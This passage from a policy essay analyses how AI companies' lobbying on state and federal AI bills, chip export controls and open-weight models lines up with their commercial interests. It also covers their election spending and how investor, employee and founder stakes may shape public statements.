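| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft wanted relief from state laws; Anthropic fought a 2025 moratorium, then drafted a narrower override | Support | Yes for the others; no for Anthropic in 2025, mostly yes in 2026 |
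| Chip export controls, 2025 | Anthropic wanted tighter controls; OpenAI wanted to restrict China but sell more easily to allies; Google and Microsoft wanted fewer limits on cloud sales abroad | Support from companies that sell only models, resistance from those that rent out chips | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Meta championed them, then grew cautious; OpenAI moved the other way; Anthropic sells closed models | Each company favours whatever it is releasing | Yes |

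OpenAI's lobbying over the EU AI Act is an early example of a company asking for less regulation in private than in public. In May 2023 Altman urged the United States Senate to regulate AI. The next month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the Act. In 2022 it had argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that carries heavier duties under the Act. The argument was reasonable, because a model that can write both recipes and medical advice is hard to classify. But any company selling GPT-3 would have argued the same, and OpenAI did so while a nonprofit board still governed the whole business.

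SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes and let California's attorney general sue those that didn't. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop most enforcement before harm had occurred. They made many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk had supported the bill about three months after xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, so the company that had just dropped its legal commitment to the public had an owner who backed the strictest rules. (He was also suing OpenAI, a much larger competitor that the bill would have covered.)

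Anthropic found SB 53 easier to support. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure and criticised the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom that August, saying it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models and asking California to avoid duplicating such rules.

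Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The analysis lists the bill's supporters and opponents, but it doesn't attribute these changes to anyone.

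Jack Clark complained in 2025 that an early version of New York's RAISE Act was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude them. Governor Kathy Hochul later had the bill rewritten along the lines of SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

Both companies also testified for Illinois's SB 315, which added annual independent audits. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models. A senator behind the Illinois package of AI bills estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. A company that already had to obey the other two states' laws could save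 money if Illinois copied them.

The objection to the Illinois audits came from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, argued that audits would be an expensive burden for startups with few or no lawyers. But the bill covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so the startups he described would not have needed an audit.

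Anthropic took its most politically damaging position in 2025, when it opposed an attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal safety law to replace the state ones. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, which angered White House officials. The Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously. That November, President Trump drafted an executive order against state AI laws. *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI* (Duffy, 2025) points out that the order's language mirrored an argument from Altman and others that a patchwork of rules would slow innovation.

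Export controls are different because a company that supports them can profit from them. Fewer advanced chips in China means weaker Chinese models, including the cheap open-weight ones that compete with Claude. Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, so it loses few customers by demanding strict rules. Its position did annoy Nvidia, a supplier that later invested in Anthropic and that publicly mocked Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling. Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to customers around the world, and both complained that the Biden administration's limits would hurt that business.

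Companies' views on open-weight models have followed their products even more closely. In July 2024, when Meta was giving away its Llama models, Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Altman said in January 2025, soon after an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over openness. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. The technology and the risks had also changed, so these shifts don't prove insincerity, but a legislator could have predicted most of them from the companies' product plans.

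### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts Senate passed the toughest of the state proposals in late July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, called them "commonsense guardrails" in the Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require each large frontier developer to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. At least every 120 days, the developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator to assess its models for catastrophic risk and determine how far they could automate AI research. The evaluator would examine the developer's latest risk report, judge whether any redactions were appropriate, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator would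 have to publish a version of its findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

Evaluators would have to be financially independent of the company, though the company could pay them at market rates if nobody else did. They would disclose to the attorney general their funding and any recent work for the company. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system. The company would also need a separate annual audit of whether it was obeying the law.

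Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use evaluators' findings to halt AI development. Evaluators would still have to look for the kind of understatement that METR found in Anthropic's August risk report, and publish their findings.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill, which would require independent evaluations of AI models, "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wrote to Finegold and to the committee negotiating the final bill on 18 and 19 August, asking them to copy Illinois instead, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, which would make results and compliance uncertain. Both objections appear in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*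 (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He thought a Massachusetts evaluation would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that these evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Helping evaluators takes staff time, which could cause delays, but the Senate's text does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

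Google's complaint about standards is stronger. Evaluations could start in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish a plan for qualifying evaluators. Companies might therefore have to hire evaluators before there were standards for them. This is a reason to delay the start by a year, but hardly to drop the requirement.

Trade associations joined the opposition. On 1 July, CCIA and SIIA (2026), which represent internet and software companies, opposed the whole AI section of an earlier House version. In another letter, they opposed a separate amendment on annual audits, citing "significant practical and implementation concerns". They begin each letter by declaring support for thoughtful AI governance, but a legislator learns far more from the rest of the letter.

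The bill would have required fewer changes from Anthropic than from some competitors, because Anthropic already published risk reports and METR had reviewed part of one in May. Suppose a full programme of evaluations costs $50 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $40 million on similar work while a rival spends $10 million. The law would cost Anthropic another $10 million a year and the rival another $40 million, so Anthropic could support it purely to raise the rival's costs.

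The bill would still take away Anthropic's freedom to end or narrow its arrangement with METR when a report becomes embarrassing. A company that expected to want that freedom would be reluctant to give it up, so Anthropic's support for the bill deserves more weight than its endorsement of SB 53.

The bill may not become law. The House passed its version without any AI provisions, and the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), the bill will die if they don't agree by 5 January 2027, when the legislative session ends.

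### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

While Anthropic was publicly supporting the Massachusetts proposal, it was showing a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that could have overridden much of it. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June.

The draft would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares the draft's most disputed provisions with the June framework, as summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and with what Anthropic said after the leak.

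| | June framework | October draft | Anthropic's response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Willing to reconsider the threshold |
| Who may block it | The government, with safeguards against abuse | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request; no other agency | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody can use the power |
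| Risks covered | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated AI research | For blocking: biological, cyber, loss of control | No specific change promised |
| Outside evaluators | Government and industry set standards for them | They register with Commerce; developers may pay them | States should have a role in setting standards |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Will rewrite this part |

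Safety advocates objected most strongly to the combination of the last row with the first two. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it might stop states from suspending dangerous models and would make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these and other reactions.

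Many critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought it gave the government much less power than the FRONTIER Act to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He also criticised it for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. Without that requirement, he argued, they would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

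Bullock did see some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including giving auditors better access to information and having them work with a company continuously. As a reason to limit the emergency powers, he said that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

The government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes, and in August a court found that the supply-chain designation had been unlawful retaliation. After this, Anthropic might reasonably want a judge to approve any order to halt a model. It would want the same thing if it cared only about revenue, so this part of the draft bill is weak evidence of its motives.

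Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked what the ideas might look like as a bill. It didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

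Cimino wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should preempt state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He compared it to federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill without preemption, so anyone who wanted legislation had to address their concerns. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept the common law on liability.

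He also defended the danger threshold. Anthropic had taken its numbers from California's SB 53, but the draft uses them differently. In SB 53, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, helps define what a company has to assess and disclose. In the draft, a risk of that size would also have to be imminent before a court could stop a model. A low casualty threshold is demanding for a disclosure rule but weak for an emergency power, and critics wanted the government to be able to act earlier.

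In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply and answers it point by point. He argues that courts can weigh harms against benefits when a chemical plant is unsafe, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thought the draft bill looked like a choice to put Anthropic's business interests first.

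*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill's preemption language, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Amodei's November outline for legislation went further than the leaked draft.

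Bad drafting probably explains part of the episode. But negotiators normally open by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic's draft asked for less than its own June framework did. Under that framework, a bill this weak should not have overridden any state laws. The draft is the best available evidence that Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2022, will ask for weaker rules in private than in public.

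The critics had interests too. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin was partly defending his own organisation's work. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, also condemned the preemption provisions, which would have affected his law. But he had just run for Congress with support from a group that Amodei helps fund, and he had little to gain from criticising Amodei's company.

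### Election spending

Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections to support candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour a lighter federal approach. Both totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got the Public First figure from the group itself.

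Leading the Future started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million that year. The group has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

Its main committee had raised about $76 million by 14 October and paid out $52 million, according to federal filings cited in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Of the $52 million, $47 million went to other committees, which then bought the advertising, so adding the transfers to the advertising counts the same money twice.

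Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. This restriction matters less than it appears to, because if the nonprofit was going to spend $20 million on lobbying and issue advertising anyway, Anthropic's gift frees $20 million from other donors for campaigns.

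Meta, which has no body charged with protecting a mission, concentrated its political spending on states where legislatures were writing AI laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state races through several groups, including one for California.

The most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. He later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). The industry group had shown that it could help defeat a legislator who regulated AI, though its spending may not have caused his loss.

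Brockman, the president of a company with a public mission, was financing a campaign against the author of a safety law. He then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. No public evidence suggests that the OpenAI Foundation had any part in this, though it may have had no authority to intervene because the money was his own.

Leading the Future avoided most close races in November, and many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Of the 48 it backed, 41 won seats in Congress, with two races undecided in early November. Its largest expenditure of the general election was more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, and the winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026)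 reports that most of the Republicans AI groups supported lost.

These results are poor evidence of what the spending achieved. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Voters also couldn't learn much about AI policy from the advertising. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

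(Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, far more than either AI network, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. He has so many businesses and political interests that his donations reveal little about AI policy in particular.)

### Positions that cost something

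The companies gave up very little by taking most of the positions in the first table. Anthropic could endorse SB 53 because it already published the kind of safety policy the bill requires, and the maximum penalty was a $1 million fine. Both companies could welcome the final RAISE Act because they had to meet similar rules in California. A general call for federal regulation carries almost no commercial risk when Congress is unlikely to pass a law.

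On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules. Grande (2026) reports that they pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that failed to meet safety standards. The pauses are more persuasive than the calls for rules, because a company earns no revenue from a model it holds back.

By comparison, Anthropic had a lot to lose by opposing the 2025 moratorium. The moratorium would have saved it the cost of obeying state laws for ten years, and opposing it antagonized people in an administration that bought Anthropic's products and could regulate it. OpenAI and Google were richer than Anthropic in 2025 and better able to afford compliance, which weakens the obvious commercial explanation that state laws would burden its competitors more. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill also goes against its commercial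 interest, though less so.

OpenAI has fewer examples than Anthropic of taking positions against its commercial interest. It supported an Illinois law that subjects it to annual outside audits, and a few months later it used that law to argue against stricter scrutiny in Massachusetts. According to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic's strategy is to have each state go further than the last, while OpenAI's is to have the states converge on one standard that Congress can adopt.

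Both strategies could benefit the public. Successive state laws let legislators learn from each other's mistakes, and a common standard lets companies spend money on safety instead of on legal fees.

### Structure or market position?

Governance structure did not predict OpenAI's positions on SB 1047, SB 53, the federal moratorium and the Massachusetts bill. They were closer to Google's than to Anthropic's, even though OpenAI has been under nonprofit control throughout and Google is part of an ordinary corporation. This may be partly because the OpenAI Foundation's strict rule on safety decisions doesn't clearly cover lobbying.

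Market position explains the companies' policy positions somewhat better. It almost completely explains their views on chips and open-weight models, and it explains why OpenAI and Google resist new legal duties. But it doesn't easily explain differences between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed frontier models. In theory, a market leader gains from rules that burden its followers, yet OpenAI was the leader in 2024 and opposed SB 1047. Either the theory is wrong or OpenAI thought the bill would burden it more than its rivals.

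Anthropic's policy record is harder to attribute to its governance structure because its trust did not elect a majority of the board until April 2026. The company opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53 before then, and circulated its weak federal draft afterwards. The trustees may have had no part in any of these decisions, but there is no sign that the majority they elected made the company's lobbying more public-spirited.

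A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's founders believe in regulation more than their competitors do. They left OpenAI, created the trust and chose the company's positions, so the structure and the positions may both reflect their existing beliefs. If so, the trust would be evidence of what the founders believed in 2023, but it would do little to guarantee what the company will lobby for if they change their minds or leave.

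With about six companies and nine measures, nobody can separate these explanations statistically. The companies also watch each other, so their positions aren't independent.

### What private comments would reveal

Companies' private comments on bills would be much better evidence of whether their positions follow commercial interest than their endorsements are. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 should count for less if the company asked California to cut the bill's maximum penalty to $1 million, and for more if it argued against the cut. The MisAnthropic Statement's organisers accuse Anthropic of weakening bills in California and New York, but they would need the letters and marked-up drafts to prove who asked for which changes.

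Lobbying reports are too vague to show whether a company's policy positions follow its commercial interest. Federal reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the amount it spent, but not which side it took. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that increase is consistent with lobbying for either strong or weak rules. Massachusetts requires lobbyists to report whether they support or oppose a bill, but when a bill covers both scooters and independent evaluators, a single answer doesn't show the company's position on the evaluators.

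Legislatures could require companies to disclose every amendment they request, after a delay if necessary to protect negotiations. Companies could also do this voluntarily, and their choice would be informative, because a company that quietly weakens the bills it endorses would have much more to lose from publishing its requests than one that asks for the same things in private as in public.

If Massachusetts passes its bill, Anthropic will have to decide whether its revised federal draft should leave that law in force. That decision would be an earlier test of whether the company's policy positions follow its commercial interest.

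## How investment and funding shape who speaks

The people who finance AI companies, the employees who own shares, and the outside groups that take donations all have their own interests in AI policy. An investor may want a company to drop a position that hurts the investor's other businesses. A think tank may soften a report about its donors without being asked.

Financial ties are easy to find in AI, but it is much harder to show that they changed what anyone said. A tie gives someone the means or motive to sway a speaker, but there is influence only if the speaker says something different because of it. Nvidia's shares in Anthropic, for example, are a tie. If Anthropic had stopped criticising Nvidia's chip sales after Nvidia bought the shares, that would be some evidence of influence.

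### What investors get for their money

Investors rarely publish their contracts, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff learned about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

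The three cloud companies received rights as well as shares. At least one agreement let the investor's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. One agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud. One investor could see the developer's weekly revenue. The FTC anonymised much of this information, so readers often can't tell which company had which right.

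At least one cloud company claimed publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's promise to buy its cloud services, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

FTC staff noted that investors had used their rights to varying degrees. Their study is good evidence of close ties between investors and developers, but because it was about competition, it offers little evidence on whether an investor ever changed what a developer told legislators.

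Investors probably get more leverage from the next funding round than from any of these rights. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that OpenAI expects its spending between 2026 and 2030 to exceed its revenue by nearly $280 billion, which is possible only if investors keep funding it.

In 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This condition is evidence that SoftBank had influence over OpenAI's legal form, but nothing public suggests that it set similar conditions on policy.

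In September 2026, Sam Altman said that going public during a major change in what models can do might push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*. The admission is awkward because OpenAI's controlling nonprofit is supposed to prevent exactly that. It was also a convenient criticism of Anthropic, which was about to go public. At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also have expectations.

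Altimeter Capital has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founder, Brad Gerstner, wanted to buy $5 billion of shares in Anthropic's offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. Altimeter would gain little from a law that helped one company at the other's expense, but it would lose if a law slowed both. Large investors with shares in both companies therefore have more reason to oppose strict regulation than to use it against a competitor, which is weak evidence against Sacks's theory of regulatory capture.

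*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. Other leading developers would give up similar stakes. Altman argued that this was the best way to share AI's gains with the public. But if a strict safety law then cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The government would have a financial interest in a company it regulates, so it would be harder to tell whether any later decision to go easy on OpenAI was meant to protect that stake.

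### Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is a good test of whether investors influence what a company says, because the two companies disagree publicly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to continue selling advanced chips to China, arguing that the sales keep the country dependent on American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named those sales as the real risk to American leadership in AI in his October 2025 reply to Sacks.

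The next month, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In January 2026, Amodei called the decision to let Nvidia make AI chips for China "crazy" and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Nvidia was discussing a further investment in Anthropic in September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* notes that the essay again called for controls on chip exports. Nvidia still bought $10 billion of non-voting shares alongside the November listing, as did Google. They were the largest buyers in a group of seven technology companies, which Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* lists.

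Anthropic's stance on export controls did not change after either investment. This is evidence that the investments did not influence it, but weaker evidence than it appears. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to hold its position. Anthropic is also one of Nvidia's large customers, so Nvidia would not gain much by quarrelling with it. A better test would be an issue that mattered a lot to Nvidia and on which Anthropic had nothing to gain.

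Their disagreement over open-weight models has the same weakness. Huang supports these models, while Amodei warns that nobody can monitor their use. Nvidia could sell more chips if many developers thrive, and Anthropic needs customers to pay extra for Claude. *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, a Bloomberg column published in The Business Times after the listing, describes both disputes as continuing. It suggests that Anthropic might soften its approach to Washington because of its duty to its new shareholders. That is speculation so far, and the founders' votes protect them from most shareholder pressure.

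Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, and the timing there looks worse. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI was dropping its support for export controls. Nvidia may have influenced the change, but OpenAI also wanted good relations with the Trump administration and was planning data centres abroad, either of which could explain it.

(Gavin Baker, the investor who had accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, thought Anthropic's shares could eventually value the company at nearly $3 trillion. He and Gerstner also wrote to Nvidia's board in November, urging it to keep open the possibility of Huang's return after he had left the company. Baker's criticism of Amodei did not obviously serve a bet against Anthropic, which makes it slightly more credible.)

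### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Before he accepted money from the Gulf, Amodei predicted how investors might influence Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

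The memo also described how investors could gain influence without any contract. An investor who might join the next round has some "soft power", because the company will hesitate to offend it. Amodei proposed finding out how much money Anthropic could raise without accepting other conditions, and holding firm if investors asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in a funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that had already invested in OpenAI, joined one in February 2026.

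Amodei wrote the memo for his own staff and it embarrassed him, so it is more credible than most of what companies say about their investors. It shows that he saw the danger of investor influence. Showing that influence occurred would require evidence such as a warning about AI in the Gulf states that Anthropic made before the investment and stopped making afterwards.

The memo weakens one argument for trusting Anthropic. The company tells legislators that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, but it abandoned a related restriction on itself when the restriction became expensive. Anthropic's own managers wanted the money, and shareholders did not force the decision.

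### What Altman owns

In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. He said he was doing the job because he loved it.

This was a strong claim to make at a hearing on AI regulation, since it implied that Altman had nothing to gain from the rules the senators wrote, but it was incomplete. He had a small indirect interest through a fund at Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, which had invested in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. OpenAI later disclosed this on its website. In 2024, Altman added that he had also once held a small stake through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and had sold it.

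Altman volunteered his lack of equity as a reason to trust him, so he should have mentioned the exceptions, even though the sums seem to have been minor and a stake in a fund is arguably not equity in OpenAI. The omission makes him somewhat less credible about his own finances, but it affects his credibility about AI much less.

Sam Altman's other investments matter more. In May 2026, Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* lists the largest as $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

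Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. He said that when the companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides". By contrast, Musk's lawyer said that Altman had led the negotiations for a 2024 content deal with Reddit while he owned a large stake in Reddit. Altman answered that others were in the room and that the board would approve the final terms.

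A chief executive can recuse himself from a contract that involves one of his investments, but Altman could not sensibly recuse himself from OpenAI's position on AI regulation every time it affected one of his. If Congress slowed the construction of data centres, for example, demand for electricity would be lower and Helion, in which he has invested, might lose customers.

Altman still owns no OpenAI shares directly, and his salary is about $76,000. At a New York Times conference, he said he should have taken equity, as Brockman had advised. Brockman's own stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier this year. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* also quotes an earlier interview in which Altman called his decision not to take equity "a big trust-destroying thing."

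A chief executive who gives up billions of dollars in equity, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI, makes people wonder what else he wants. Hansmann's theory of nonprofits would predict more trust instead, since people should trust a leader who cannot profit from misleading them, but Altman always had other ways to profit. Legislators would at least have found ordinary shares easy to understand.

A legislator can't learn much about OpenAI from Sam Altman's lack of shares. Greg Brockman could lose about $3 billion if the company's value fell by 10%, and the employees who help write its policy papers also own shares.

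### Employees who own shares

Nearly 600 Anthropic employees each made more than $100 million from their stock options when the company listed, and thousands more made over $1 million, according to an estimate cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on*. A 10% fall in the share price could cost each of those 600 at least $10 million.

Some of the best witnesses on AI risk have a financial stake in the company they would be speaking about. They can see unreleased models, but telling a journalist anything alarming might reduce their own wealth, so they have a reason to be careful even without instructions from the company.

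Some employees have spoken anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, ten weeks before the listing, because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He had also worked at OpenAI, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then confirmed that the company believes AI poses an extinction risk. His own estimate of that risk was more than 10% within the next decade.

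Hubinger made that statement while still employed, shortly before a share sale from which he presumably stood to gain. The statement seems unlikely to have helped promote the shares, so it deserves more weight than the same estimate in a company advertisement. But these examples include only employees who spoke, and nobody knows how many others kept quiet.

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

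Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would stop using them and would not enforce the existing ones.

OpenAI's exit terms are about the clearest evidence in this field that money shaped who spoke. The company offered departing employees a large financial benefit to stay silent, and former employees signed, all while OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company.

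### Does giving away 80% remove the motive?

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder whose shares were worth $20 billion at the offering price would keep $4 billion.

The pledge probably reduces the founder's personal motive to protect the share price. If the shares lost half their value, the founder's own fortune would fall by $2 billion instead of $10 billion. However, someone with $4 billion can afford nearly all the same things as someone with $20 billion, so neither loss would change the founder's life much. A fortune that large is mostly useful for power, status and projects, and a donor keeps some of each.

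The founder's charities would lose the other $8 billion. A founder who cares about them might fight as hard for that money as for their own, and with a clearer conscience. If the founder believes that $8 billion could save a million lives, keeping quiet about a worrying test result could seem like the ethical choice. The pledge replaces a selfish reason to keep the share price high with an unselfish one, which doesn't help a legislator who wants to know about the test result.

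The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale, because it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

A pledge to donate shares would do more for credibility if Anthropic's founders transferred the shares early to a foundation they did not control, and that foundation sold them. After the sale, the charitable money would no longer depend on Anthropic. If the founders only promise to give later, the size of the gift depends on the share price in the meantime, when the important laws may pass.

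The pledge can still be sincere. It is generous, and people who only wanted to be rich would not have made it, but it is better evidence of the founders' character than of their independence from the company.

### Is Anthropic the sole funder of AI safety?

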